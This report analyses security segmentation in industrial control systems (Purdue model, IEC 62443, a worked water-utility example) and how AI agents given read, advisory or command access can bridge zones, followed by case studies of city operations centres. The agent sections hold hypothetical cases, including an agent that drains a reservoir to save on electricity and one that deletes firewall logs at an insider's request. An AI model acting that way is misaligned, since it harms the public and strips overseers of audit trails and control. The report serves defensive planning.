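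Equipment at the lower levels has more direct control over the machinery and is less able to protect itself. Many older grid devices, for example, can't check who sent a command. In *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation*, a working paper for a US oil and gas study, Garton (2019) rates the risk as low at levels 4 and 5 and critical at levels 0 and 1. The lower levels therefore rely on barriers above them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends firewalls that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer can't contact a pump controller directly.

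The model's creators did not design it for security, and specialists disagree about how useful it still is. In a 2019 conference debate described by SANS, Brad Hegrat called it essentially dead because business and industrial networks had merged. Joel Langill agreed that it was probably dead as a network design, but thought it still showed how the pieces should fit together. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues call it a baseline whose strict hierarchy is hard to maintain once a grid company relies on cloud services.

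### Buffer networks and one-way links

The buffer at level 3.5, which engineers call a demilitarised zone (DMZ), was added later. The control network sends copies of its readings to a server in the buffer, and office computers fetch them from there, so neither side opens a connection to the other.

Firewalls guard both edges of the buffer, but a wrong setting could still let a command through. A one-way link, also called a data diode or unidirectional gateway, prevents this by carrying data in only one direction. If the link sends readings from level 2 up to level 3, a problem at level 3 or above can't spread down through it. This also means nobody can use the link to repair equipment remotely.

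One-way links still let wrong readings out. If a faulty sensor reports a full reservoir, the link sends the error to everyone who relies on the data. NIST reports that companies vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic, and advises making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

### Zones and conduits

The 62443 standards replace fixed levels with zones, which are groups of assets that share security requirements. A conduit is a set of communication channels between zones. Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), sets out a seven-step procedure.

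1. Define the system, including its perimeter and every access point.
2. Make a first assessment of the risk.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits. Business computers go in different zones from control equipment. The standard also has separate rules for safety equipment, wireless devices, devices that connect only temporarily and devices that connect through outside networks.
4. Compare the risk with what the organisation can tolerate.
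5. Where the risk is too high, assess each zone and conduit in detail. This means identifying threats and weaknesses, estimating likelihood and harm, setting a target security level and adding protection until the remaining risk is tolerable.
6. Document the requirements and assumptions.
7. Get the approval of the asset owner, the organisation responsible for the system.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which applies the scheme to railway signalling, assigns every piece of hardware, every program and every administrator to exactly one zone. An encrypted connection is enough between two zones with the same requirements, but zones with different requirements need a filter or a one-way link.

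Someone still has to decide which traffic each conduit allows. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) cites a complaint that there is little guidance on building conduits, and adds that a security level alone doesn't determine what to allow.

### Security levels and the seven requirements

The standards grade protection from 1 to 4.

| Security level | What it should withstand |
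|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation, such as those by governments |

The level in step 5 is a target. Engineers then look for products that can meet it and check what level the finished system achieves. A weak component is acceptable if another measure makes up for it.

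Each level applies to seven "foundational requirements".

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Verify which person or device is connecting |
| Use control | Limit users to the actions their jobs need |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes |
| Data confidentiality | Keep data from people with no right to see it |
| Restricted data flow | Divide the network and limit traffic between its parts |
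| Timely response to events | Detect, record and respond to security events |
| Resource availability | Keep the system running under stress or attack |

Restricted data flow matters most for containment. In part 3-3, IEC (2013) divides it into segmenting the network, protecting zone boundaries, restricting general messaging such as email, and separating applications from one another. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a checklist from an open-source software project, lists three stronger forms of boundary protection. A boundary can refuse all traffic that is not specifically permitted, cut the zone off completely ("island mode"), or block all traffic if the boundary device breaks ("fail close").

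Failing closed keeps a fault from spreading but may leave operators unable to see their equipment. In March 2019, an attack made firewalls at sPower, a US wind and solar company, reboot repeatedly. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, this disrupted communications for more than 12 hours and left grid staff unable to monitor 500 megawatts of generation across three states, although no customers lost power. The IEC says security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential services.

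Under the same requirement, control and business systems may also have to work without each other. *Market Research on IIoT Standard Compliance Monitoring Providers* (2023) gives the example of a control system that would break this rule because it also checks logins for another network. Colonial Pipeline had segmented its systems, but they weren't fully independent, since it couldn't restart the pipeline without some of its business systems.

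### A small water utility

A small water utility might have radio sensors in its reservoir, pump controllers at four stations, a control room, a data archive and a billing office. Pressure switches wired directly to the pumps would stop them if the pressure got too high. The utility would put the sensors in their own zone because they are wireless, and the switches in another because they are safety equipment.

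| Zone | Contents | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radio sensors in the reservoir | 2 |
| Pumps | Pump controllers | 2 |
| Safety | Pressure switches | 3 |
| Control room | Operators' screens and the SCADA server | 2 |
| Archive | Copies of flow readings, in a buffer network | 2 |
| Billing | Customer accounts and email | Ordinary office security |

The targets can differ between requirements. For the pumps, the utility might choose

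$$(2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 1,\ 3,\ 2,\ 2),$$

in the order of the seven requirements above. Confidentiality gets only a 1 because pump speeds aren't secret. Restricted data flow gets a 3 because the old controllers obey any correctly formed command that reaches them.

Six zones make 15 possible pairs, but the utility connects only five of them.

| Conduit | What it lets through | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
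| Sensors to control room | Water levels | Commands to the sensors |
| Control room to pumps, and back | Start, stop and pressure settings one way, pump status the other | New controller programs, except during planned maintenance |
| Safety to control room | Alarms | Commands to the pressure switches |
| Control room to archive | Copies of flow readings, over a one-way link | Everything in the other direction |
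| Archive to billing | Daily flow totals, when billing requests them | Everything else |

Suppose someone in the billing office opens an infected email. The malicious software may spread to every computer in the office, because boundaries between zones don't stop movement within a zone. It might also damage the archive if the archive's software has a flaw. But it can't reach the pumps, because the one-way link carries nothing back to the control room.

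A mistake in the control room can get further, because the scheme checks whether the control room may send a given kind of command, not whether the command is sensible. If an operator types 40 bar instead of 4.0, the controllers can reject the number as out of range. But if the operator types 6 bar, the conduit lets it through as a permitted pressure setting. A switch set to stop the pump at 7 bar won't act, and an old pipe that can withstand only 5 bar may burst.

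Attackers exploited the same gap in December 2016, when malicious software called Industroyer caused a power cut in Kyiv by sending valid commands to open circuit breakers. Monitoring tools that didn't decode the protocol couldn't distinguish these commands from genuine ones.

If the pump manufacturer wants to diagnose faults remotely, the utility needs a sixth conduit to what the standard calls an external network, one connected to the system but not part of it. The utility can decide when the manufacturer connects and what it may change, but it can't decide how the manufacturer divides its own network. If the manufacturer has similar access at 50 utilities, one mistake at the manufacturer could affect all of them, however well each utility has arranged its zones.

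### What the scheme is built to bound

The scheme limits how far a break-in or a fault can spread through one system. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, its primary goal is to keep problems in the business network from reaching the control equipment. In the branching model, the scheme lowers $R$ among one operator's zones. It protects less against shared causes, such as a flaw in every firewall of one make.

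IEC counts people who unintentionally change settings as a possible threat, so accidents are within the standard's scope. But the higher levels are defined by attackers with greater means, and accidents appear only at level 1. Raising a zone from level 2 to level 4 makes it much harder for a foreign government to break in, but does less to stop an engineer with a valid account from entering a wrong number. Some strict measures, such as requiring a second person's approval, would help with both.

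Safety equipment has its own standards, including IEC 61511. These use "safety integrity levels", also numbered 1 to 4, which measure how reliably a device works when it is needed. *IEC 62443*, a set of engineering notes published online, warns against substituting one scale for the other. An extremely reliable pressure switch could still be easy to tamper with.

### Whether it covers dependence between sectors

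None of the seven steps specifically covers how a failure of the system would affect other sectors or how their failures would affect it. A few parts of the standards come close. For example, IEC includes emergency power under resource availability, but the requirement applies to the control system, not the machinery. The water utility could meet it with batteries that keep the operators' screens on while the pumps are stopped.

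Part 3-2 also lets engineers group assets by the organisation responsible for them. Two companies that shared a control system could therefore treat it as one system and put each company's equipment in its own zones. They would have to agree on how much risk to accept, because the standard defines tolerable risk as what "an organization" deems acceptable.

That definition can leave other sectors' losses out of the calculation. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that stops the pumps for a day, costing the utility £50,000 and the local hospital and factories £2 million. A barrier that prevents the fault costs £10,000 a year. That is more than the utility's own expected loss of £1,000 a year, but less than the total expected loss of £41,000. The standard allows the utility to count the hospital's losses, and it tells organisations to consider their legal obligations. But a utility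 that counted only its own losses could complete all seven steps and still leave the barrier out.

Garton deals more directly with outside organisations by proposing a "trusted partner zone" for connections to suppliers, banks and similar partners. This zone may connect to ordinary business systems but not to the industrial control zone. The paper weakens this rule by saying that partners who support SCADA can connect through parts of the control network instead. The zone controls what partners can send, but it doesn't help the company keep working when a partner stops operating.

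New kinds of company, such as energy aggregators, are also hard to fit into the scheme. Aggregators coordinate large numbers of small solar plants and batteries over the internet and deal with grid companies through electricity markets. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues warn that these connections bypass the traditional boundaries of control networks entirely, and want engineers to include them explicitly when drawing up zones and conduits.

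### How well operators carry it out

The 62443 standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires energy companies to manage security risks but doesn't prescribe a technical standard. In North America, NERC's security rules for the main grid are binding, and companies that break them can be fined.

The best evidence about how well the boundaries hold comes from tests in which staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitate attackers. CISA (2023) describes a test in which the agency's team moved between several geographically separate sites of a large infrastructure organisation with mature security. CISA (2024) reports that in a later test the team took over a domain controller, a server that manages accounts across a network, and reached an operator's screen for industrial equipment. The team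 first got in through a back door left over from another company's security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a notice from the water sector's security information centre.

These tests don't show how common weak segmentation is. The organisation in the second test had asked for it, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, and organisations that volunteer may be better or worse protected than others. CISA's staff were also deliberately looking for a way through, so an accidental fault might not spread the same way. The tests do show that an organisation with a good reputation for security can still have internal boundaries that fail.

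Real attackers have crossed these boundaries too. In 2015, attackers who had broken into the business networks of Ukrainian power companies cut power to 230,000 customers. Between 2015 and 2017, a group known as Dragonfly reached operational systems at energy companies in the United States and Europe, though it didn't disrupt them. But attacks and faults that a firewall stops rarely become news, so these cases don't show how often the boundaries work.

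## What an AI agent's access does to those divisions

The small water utility in the previous section had six zones, and a one-way link kept anything in the billing office from reaching the pumps. Suppose the utility buys an AI agent to cut its electricity bill and spot failing pumps. The effect on those zones depends on whether the agent reads data exported from the control network, advises an operator inside that network, or sends commands itself.

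| | Reads exported data | Advises an operator | Sends commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduits it uses | Archive to business network | Sensors and pumps to control room, plus a link to the vendor if the model runs there | The same, plus control room to pumps |
| Permissions it needs | Read copied readings, create and cancel work orders | Read live readings and alarms, write to the operator's screen | The same, plus start and stop pumps and change pressure settings |
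| A wrong but authorised action | Cancels a pump inspection | Recommends 6 bar for a pipe that can withstand 5 | Sets 6 bar itself |
| Damage | A pump fails weeks later | The pipe bursts if the operator agrees | The pipe bursts |
| Who or what could stop it | Maintenance staff | The operator | A limit in the pump controller |

### Reading exported data

In the first design, the agent runs in the business network and uses copies of readings from the archive. The utility has to allow more detailed data through one conduit, because the daily flow totals that billing receives are too coarse to show a pump wearing out. The one-way link still carries nothing back to the control room, so the agent can't send commands to the pumps.

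An agent can still do harm through the business systems. For example, a broken sensor might keep reporting the same healthy value, leading the agent to cancel a pump inspection. The pump might then fail three weeks later, but maintenance staff would have had that time to notice the problem.

The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, encourage this kind of design in guidance they published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. They call it "push-based", meaning that the control network sends out the data the AI needs and the AI has no standing access to that network.

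Staff can undo the separation without changing the network. If an engineer types the agent's pumping schedule into the control system every Monday, the agent is in effect advising an operator.

### Advising an operator

An agent that advises operators needs live readings and a way to show its advice on their screens. If its model runs in the vendor's cloud, the readings have to leave the control room, and the one-way link can't bring the advice back, so the utility needs a new two-way conduit to an outside network. A model that runs on the utility's own computers avoids this. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking vendors whether their products can work on site or without a constant internet connection.

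If the operator accepts a recommendation, the command comes from the operator's own account, and the pump controller treats it like any other. The operator is therefore the main safeguard, and needs enough time, skill and independent information to disagree. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, and that false alarms may distract them. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

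A more accurate agent can make operator review a weaker safeguard. Suppose an agent makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 500 is wrong, which is about 15 errors a year. If the operator catches 90% of them, about 1.5 a year become commands. A better model might halve the number of errors, but an operator used to good advice might then catch only half of them. About 3.7 wrong recommendations a year would then become commands, more than twice as many as before.

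### Sending commands

The third design gives the agent permission to start and stop the pumps and change their pressure settings. This design carries the most risk. Yet if the model runs in the control room, the agent can use the operators' existing conduit, so the utility may not have to change any firewall rules.

An agent can cause damage even when no single number is wrong. If told to save electricity, it might wait for the cheap night rate to pump and let the reservoir fall to 15% by the evening. Leaving a pump off is normal, and the pressure switches won't act because the pressure never gets too high. If a large fire breaks out at nine, the firefighters may run short of water.

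*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent from recent research that responds to suspected break-ins and could interrupt an industrial process directly. After training on 14 days of network traffic, it reads six packet counts and decides whether to reboot a live process. Even if it rebooted needlessly only once in 100,000 decisions, an agent making one decision a minute would interrupt the process about five times a year.

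Two weeks may also be too short. Software that learns what is normal needs a learning period that covers every way the plant operates, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Two weeks in spring would not include a summer drought or the annual maintenance shutdown, when unusual traffic is harmless.

### Commands that are valid but wrong

In many industrial protocols, a command contains little more than an address, a code for the action and a value. It doesn't include the reason for the action, so a firewall can't check whether that reason is good.

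Firewalls can check more than the sender and the protocol. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, describes two finer checks. Deep packet inspection reads a message's content and can distinguish a request to read a value from an order to change it. A schema lists the structures and values that the utility expects, and the boundary rejects everything else. CISA adds that operators can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so they might be able to limit an agent to changing one pump's pressure setting.

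Two commands show the limits of these checks. One sets the pressure to 6 bar on the line with the old pipe, and the other stops a pump while its standby is disassembled in the workshop.

| Check | Set pressure to 6 bar | Stop the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender have a valid account? | Passes | Passes |
| Is the message correctly formed? | Passes | Passes |
| May this sender change this setting? | Passes | Passes |
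| Is the value in the permitted range? | Passes if the limit is 8 bar, fails if it is 5 | No value to check |
| Is the command safe for the plant as it is now? | Fails | Fails |

The utility could catch the first command by setting a separate limit for each line. Catching the second requires a rule about the state of the plant, such as one that keeps at least one pump running at each station, and engineers can write such rules only for problems they think of. CISA describes this kind of monitoring, which defines the range of valid behaviour much as a simple safety system does, but warns that predicting a command's effect on the process takes a sophisticated understanding of how the plant behaves in different conditions.

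Human operators also send valid commands that are wrong, but they send fewer, and they usually know about the pump on the workshop floor because they have walked past it. Ordinary control software sends only the commands that someone programmed, so engineers can list and test them beforehand, whereas an agent may combine permitted commands in an order nobody has tested.

An agent could also weaken anomaly detection. NCSC notes that this defence works well in control systems because their processes are repetitive and their commands follow a consistent pattern. If an agent adjusts the pumps every few minutes in response to prices and weather, the commands become less regular, and a harmful one will probably be harder to detect.

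### How an agent joins zones without breaking a rule

Suppose the utility also lets the agent read customer accounts so that it can predict demand more accurately. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent read from billing, the archive and the control room, and send commands to the pumps.

Before the agent was added, the one-way link stopped anything in the archive or the billing office from affecting the pumps through the network, as intended. With the agent in place, both can affect the pumps.

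An error in billing could reach the pumps through the agent. Suppose a clerk means to record one house as disconnected but enters the code for the whole estate. The agent reads the record, predicts lower demand and reduces the pressure, leaving 800 homes with a trickle. The firewalls work as designed but don't stop this, because the agent reads a message it is permitted to read and then writes a new one under its own account, so no message passes directly from billing to the pumps.

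A good risk assessment might catch the problem before anyone installs the agent. The railway signalling scheme in the previous section assigns every program to exactly one zone. If the utility did the same, it would have to put the agent in the control room's zone and treat its link to billing as a filtered conduit into that zone. The filter could remove malicious code from a billing record, but it would let through a record containing the clerk's mistake because that record is otherwise ordinary.

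Separate logins don't solve this either. CISA advises against connecting the login systems of business and control networks, because an intruder who breaks into one could then enter the other. The utility can follow this advice by giving the agent two accounts, but the agent can still use what it learns with one account when it acts with the other.

NCSC is stricter and advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over equipment. In the May 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC suggests giving agents separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. This would help if the reader could pass on only a few specified values, such as tomorrow's expected demand, and the actuator rejected any sudden change. If the reader could send free text, the two agents together would be much like one agent with both sets of permissions.

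The permissions of the person who gives the instruction matter too. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both, although the insider has no authority to delete logs. An employee who only wanted to tidy up could make the same request.

### What the official guidance recommends

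Of the four recent government publications on these questions, only the December 2025 principles deal specifically with AI in control systems. In a table that lists typical uses but doesn't forbid others, CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive machine-learning models at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at the business levels, 4 and 5, where they may work on exported data. At level 3, the table also lists AI systems that make recommendations to operators.

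CISA and ASD's ACSC give firmer advice on reliability. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. This advice is narrower than it seems, since "safety" in their guidance always means functional safety, which concerns physical harm from equipment. A language model that picks the cheapest hours for pumping arguably makes no safety decision until the reservoir runs low.

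The same guidance partly fills this gap by also recommending that operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and that they be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that if AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They also list a higher risk of cascading failure among the possible effects of unreliable AI, because AI ties actions more tightly together.

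Several of the eight principles that NCSC published in January apply to an AI agent, though none is specifically about AI and all are goals rather than minimum requirements. Every connection should start from inside the control network, and outsiders who need access should go through an intermediary in the buffer network. Before adding a connection, an operator should record any new dependency it would create, including whether the failure of a business system could stop the physical process.

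The April guide on zero trust has no section on AI either. Zero trust is an approach in which the network checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. In the guide, CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective controls but "not foolproof", because staff can misconfigure it or grant too much access. CISA also recommends designing each zone to keep working without outside networks. At the water utility, the pumps would then keep running if the agent became unavailable.

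The May guidance is the most restrictive. It limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which excludes running a city's pumps. ASD's ACSC also wants the people who design or run a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Taken literally, the May guidance rules out the third design and probably much of the second, which the December principles allow with safeguards. The two documents can be reconciled if the adviser is a narrow predictive model and not a language-model agent, but utilities that each read only one of them could reach different decisions. The May guidance mainly covers agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December principles for control systems.

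### What vendors offer

Most products still seem closer to the first two designs than to the third. Krans and Idzikowski (2026) report in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial agents are at an early stage, monitoring equipment and notifying people. In their example, an agent finds that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run, not on elapsed time. It recommends a new maintenance schedule, and an operator decides whether to adopt it. Both authors work for ACS, which builds industrial control systems, so they know the field but also have a commercial interest in it.

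Krans and Idzikowski expect the next agents to test recommendations on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, before engineers apply them. They expect agents that change control logic by themselves to come later, with people still overseeing them in high-risk plants. They add that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools, often without clear rules from their companies. The design a company has approved may therefore not be the one its staff use.

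Xylem Vue, a software platform for the water industry, describes its agents as "autonomous coordinators" that interact with business systems while people validate critical decisions (Water Online, *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*). This arrangement resembles the first design. The platform is also developing agents that connect operational data with AI-assisted decisions (Water Online, *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance*). Those agents could fit the first design or the second, depending on whether they read exported copies or live data.

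Some products may move the boundary into the vendor's software. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* describes governance as part of the layer that controls a model's access to a utility's operational systems. Such a layer could enforce detailed limits on each action. But if one company supplies both the agent and the layer, a single faulty update could affect both, while a limit in the pump controller would still work.

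A utility might also acquire AI without choosing to deploy an agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and they expect more devices that can help change how a process is controlled. They advise operators to require vendors to disclose AI features, explain where the models run and let the operator turn the features off.

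Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* announces an industry alliance's guide to where agents have worked for water utilities and where utilities should avoid them. The guide is due in January 2027.

### Whether existing standards are enough

One reasonable view is that an agent is just another connection, which engineers already know how to secure. The agencies partly agree. ASD's ACSC recommends managing AI within existing cybersecurity frameworks because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to add AI as they would any other new control system, with remote access through the existing buffer network or a jump host, a hardened computer that controls entry. The 62443 standards already require operators to limit each user to the actions its job needs.

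For the first design, the reply is right. The one-way link works whether the program reading the archive is an agent or a spreadsheet.

#### Mistakes by an authorised agent

The reply is weaker for an agent that can send commands. Multi-factor authentication, encryption and intrusion detection are mostly meant to stop unauthorized users, and the agent is authorized. Limits on values, rules about the state of the plant, independent pressure switches and human approval would stop its mistakes. Existing security and safety standards include versions of all of these, but a utility could give the agent a properly secured connection without adding any of them.

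The agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its connection. CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review every change to a control system before someone authorises it. This works for a new pump controller, but a vendor can replace the model behind the agent without changing the accounts, conduits or firewall rules, so the utility may not know there is anything to review. Its contract would have to require the vendor to give notice of new models and time to test them.

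The agencies acknowledge some of these limits. ASD's ACSC notes that rules made for people don't always work for agents and that the relevant standards are immature. CISA and ASD's ACSC find that international technical standards for AI mostly cover IT systems, not control systems.

Premise 4, that AI opens paths existing barriers don't stop, is therefore plausible for agents that can send commands or carry information between zones. Such a path exists only if the utility grants the permissions that create it. It also lies within one operator, so an error would need a further link to reach another sector.

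#### One vendor with many customers

A vendor whose agent serves 50 water utilities poses the same problem as the pump manufacturer in the previous section. Existing standards don't solve it, because each utility would assess the risk to its own pumps without having to consider what happens if all 50 utilities fail together and no neighbour has a spare crew or water tanker to lend.

An existing measure, just-in-time access, would help here. The utility opens the vendor's connection only when it is needed. Suppose the agent misbehaves for one hour. With permanent access, it could affect all 50 utilities. If each utility opened the connection for two hours a week, at times spread evenly through the week, the chance that one utility's window overlapped the bad hour would be

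$$\frac{2+1}{168} \approx 1.8\%,$$

and on average the error would reach about one utility of the 50. If they all chose the same Tuesday morning, the average would be the same, but the error would hit either nobody or everybody. A lasting flaw would reach all 50 within a week in any case, although the first to suffer could warn the others.

Just-in-time access suits an agent that diagnoses faults once a week, but the third design lacks this protection because its agent runs the pumps all day and needs permanent access.

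A utility also needs to be able to disconnect an agent that goes wrong. NCSC recommends an isolation plan, which might include cutting off one supplier while keeping the others connected. Closing the connection may not cancel tasks the agent has already scheduled, a problem raised in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. If the agent has already instructed a controller to stop a pump at ten that night, the pump will stop at ten unless someone cancels the instruction.

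After that, the utility has to run without the agent. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Losing an agent should be easier to cope with than losing all automation, because the old automatic controls can take over if the utility has kept them and someone still knows the right settings.

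## City operations centres and digital twins that join several sectors

A mistake by an AI agent inside a water utility can reach another sector only if something links the two. Cities have been building such links for more than a decade, mostly without AI agents. An operations centre is a control room that brings together data, and sometimes commands, from several city services. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that its owners keep up to date with data from that system. A twin may cover a single pumping station or, as in one British project, the networks of an electricity company, a water company and a telephone company.

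### Showing, recommending and commanding

These systems have different degrees of power. They may show data, recommend an action or issue commands.

| Degree of power | Example during a flood | How an error could reach another service |
|---|---|---|
| Showing data | A map marks a flooded substation and the streets without traffic lights | Staff elsewhere believe the map and act on it |
| Recommending action | The software suggests closing a road to keep it free for repair crews | Someone accepts the suggestion |
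| Issuing commands | The software turns the lights red along that road | The equipment obeys, unless it has limits of its own |

One centre can have different powers over different services. It might control the traffic lights but only display power cuts. Its staff may also have legal authority that its software lacks, for example to phone a bus company and order a diversion.

Suppose a centre receives data from $m$ services and can command equipment in $n$ of them. An error in one service's data could then reach another service's equipment, with no person in between, along at most

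$$n(m-1)$$

routes. A centre that only shows data from six services has no such routes. Command of the traffic lights would create up to five, and command of all six services up to 30. The real number would be smaller, because most decisions would depend on only some of the data.

### Rio de Janeiro's operations centre

Heavy rain in April 2010 killed more than 200 people in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In the capital, it flooded the main roads and disrupted power, gas and water supplies. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, enlisted IBM to help plan a centre that could coordinate the response to such emergencies. According to the Centre for Public Impact, Paes also wanted it to handle transport and utility problems and coordinate security at large events.

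The centre, known as the COR, opened in 2011. *The maintenance of urban circulation* describes how it worked in 2014, when Luque-Ayala and Marvin interviewed its managers. More than 400 people worked there for 32 city agencies and 12 private companies, including bus operators and the electricity company, Light. Staff could see on a map where the power was out and where the waste lorries were. But each agency kept its own control room, operating systems and procedures. Agency representatives met three times a day for 15 minutes, and the COR's coordinators pressed slow agencies to act faster.

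Rio's centre therefore mostly shows data and relies on persuasion to get things done. Its formal authority has since grown. A 2023 decree put the city's civil defence department under the COR's supervision, according to Defesa Civil do Rio's *Plano de Contingência* (2025). Even so, when Rio hosted the G20 summit in November 2024, a separate committee made the security decisions, and the COR supplied it with maps, forecasts and camera feeds.

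*Urban resilience in major events*, a case study of that summit, credits cooperation among more than 40 agencies with helping to keep the city safe and its services running. It doesn't compare the summit with a similar event run without the centre, so it can't separate the COR's effect from that of road closures and extra security forces.

Luque-Ayala and Marvin also warn that the cameras and maps create an "illusion of total control". When they visited, the centre still did not monitor the sewers or the new cable cars in some of the city's favelas.

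### India's command centres

India's Smart Cities Mission ran from 2015 to March 2025 and covered 100 cities. Command centres became its most visible product. The Prayagraj centre is officially meant to collate information so that different organisations can decide faster and respond together (Prayagraj Division's *Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC)*). In Pimpri-Chinchwad, near Pune, the contractor Mahindra promised a system covering water, sewerage, traffic, parking and surveillance cameras.

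India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the centre in Dehradun, the capital of Uttarakhand state, in *Project Management and Execution*. The centre opened in March 2022 and had cost about 2.6 billion rupees by the end of 2023. Its contract required field equipment to work at least 97% of the time. In November 2023, auditors and city officials checked how much of it was working.

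| Equipment | Installed | Working | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 517 | 505 | 98% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Emergency call boxes | 107 | 60 | 56% |
| Environmental sensors | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Traffic sensors | 76 | 21 | 28% |

A single inspection can't establish how much of the time the equipment works, but most of these figures are far below the target. Managers blamed the unexpected removal of equipment at various sites, some of it required by roadworks under the same smart-city programme.

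Dehradun's centre can adjust traffic signals, but it has little power over other services. Its builders spent 45.5 million rupees on software to track waste collection in real time. The city corporation, which collects the waste, had not used the software by February 2025, despite several written requests. The CAG of India's *Governance Framework* found poor coordination among departments even though they all had representatives on joint committees. Auditors were more positive about the city's water project, which installed a separate SCADA system.

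Other Indian audits describe delays and cancellations. In Karnataka, the command centre's contractor finished late and the state didn't enforce the penalties (CAG of India's *Financial Management*). In Chennai, the company in charge dropped eight planned projects, including technology schemes, without valid justification (DT Next's *Fund diversion, scrapped tech projects in Smart City Mission*). The housing ministry's framework for measuring the centres relies on cities to assess themselves (MoHUA's *ICCC Maturity Assessment Framework (IMAF) 2.0*).

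The centres' future has been in doubt since the Mission ended. *Smart cities' command rooms face uncertainty* (Chatterjee, 2025) reports that each centre costs 20 to 30 million rupees a year to run. If a city cut the maintenance budget but kept the screens on, the data would get worse without any visible change in the room.

### Hangzhou's City Brain

City Brain has more direct power than Rio's centre because its software changes traffic lights. The government of Hangzhou, in eastern China, launched it with the technology company Alibaba in 2016. A 2015 report had ranked the city's traffic as the fifth most congested in China, according to SHINE's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache*. The system uses traffic and weather data to adjust the signals. It also plans routes for ambulances before they leave, according to Beijing Review's *Free Flowing*. The police work with the system and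 report its results.

The best-known result is a 15.3% rise in average speed on roads with 128 junctions under City Brain's control (Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*). A police official also said that travel time had been halved. That can't be typical, since a 15.3% rise in speed shortens a trip of fixed length by only about 13%:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.153} \approx 0.13.$$

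Police in Xiaoshan district reported that emergency vehicles saved an average of seven minutes per mission (China Daily (2018)). This figure comes from officials and state media, not independent researchers. Traffic might also have improved for other reasons, such as new metro lines.

The figures for a newer traffic-signal system in Beijing raise a similar question. *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light*, a case study from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in travel time on major roads. On trips of the same length, that rise in speed would cut travel time by less than 14%, so the two figures probably cover different trips or times of day.

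### Britain's CReDo digital twin

The Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) is a planning tool and does not issue commands. It combines data from Anglian Water, the telephone company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks. Its first phase covered flooding, according to Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo report 1*.

In outline, the twin works in four steps.

1. A simulation estimates where flooding would occur under a given climate scenario.
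2. A failure model estimates which substations, pumping stations and telephone exchanges the flood would disable.
3. The twin follows the links between the networks to find what else would stop working.
4. Planners use the results to decide what to protect.

Each company keeps control of its own equipment. They also have reasons to guard their data, since an attacker could use a list of the assets whose loss would do the most harm. In *Discovery Phase Show and Tell*, Daniel and Christou (2023) present a distributed data system as the way to share information between sectors while keeping it secure and confidential.

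### If the centre went dark

None of these systems seems essential to basic electricity or water service. The effects listed in the table are inferences from how each system works, since nobody has published a test of switching one off.

| System | What would probably stop | What would probably continue |
|---|---|---|
| Rio's COR | The shared map, joint meetings in the control room, coordination of road closures | Power, buses and waste collection, from their own control rooms |
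| Dehradun | Central control of traffic signals, camera feeds, emergency call boxes | Water supply and waste collection |
| City Brain | Signal changes in response to traffic, route planning for ambulances | Traffic lights, if each junction stores a timetable |
| CReDo | Planning studies | All three companies' services |

The 2022 Rogers outage cut off remote control of about a quarter of Toronto's traffic lights, but the lights kept working, which supports the guess about City Brain.

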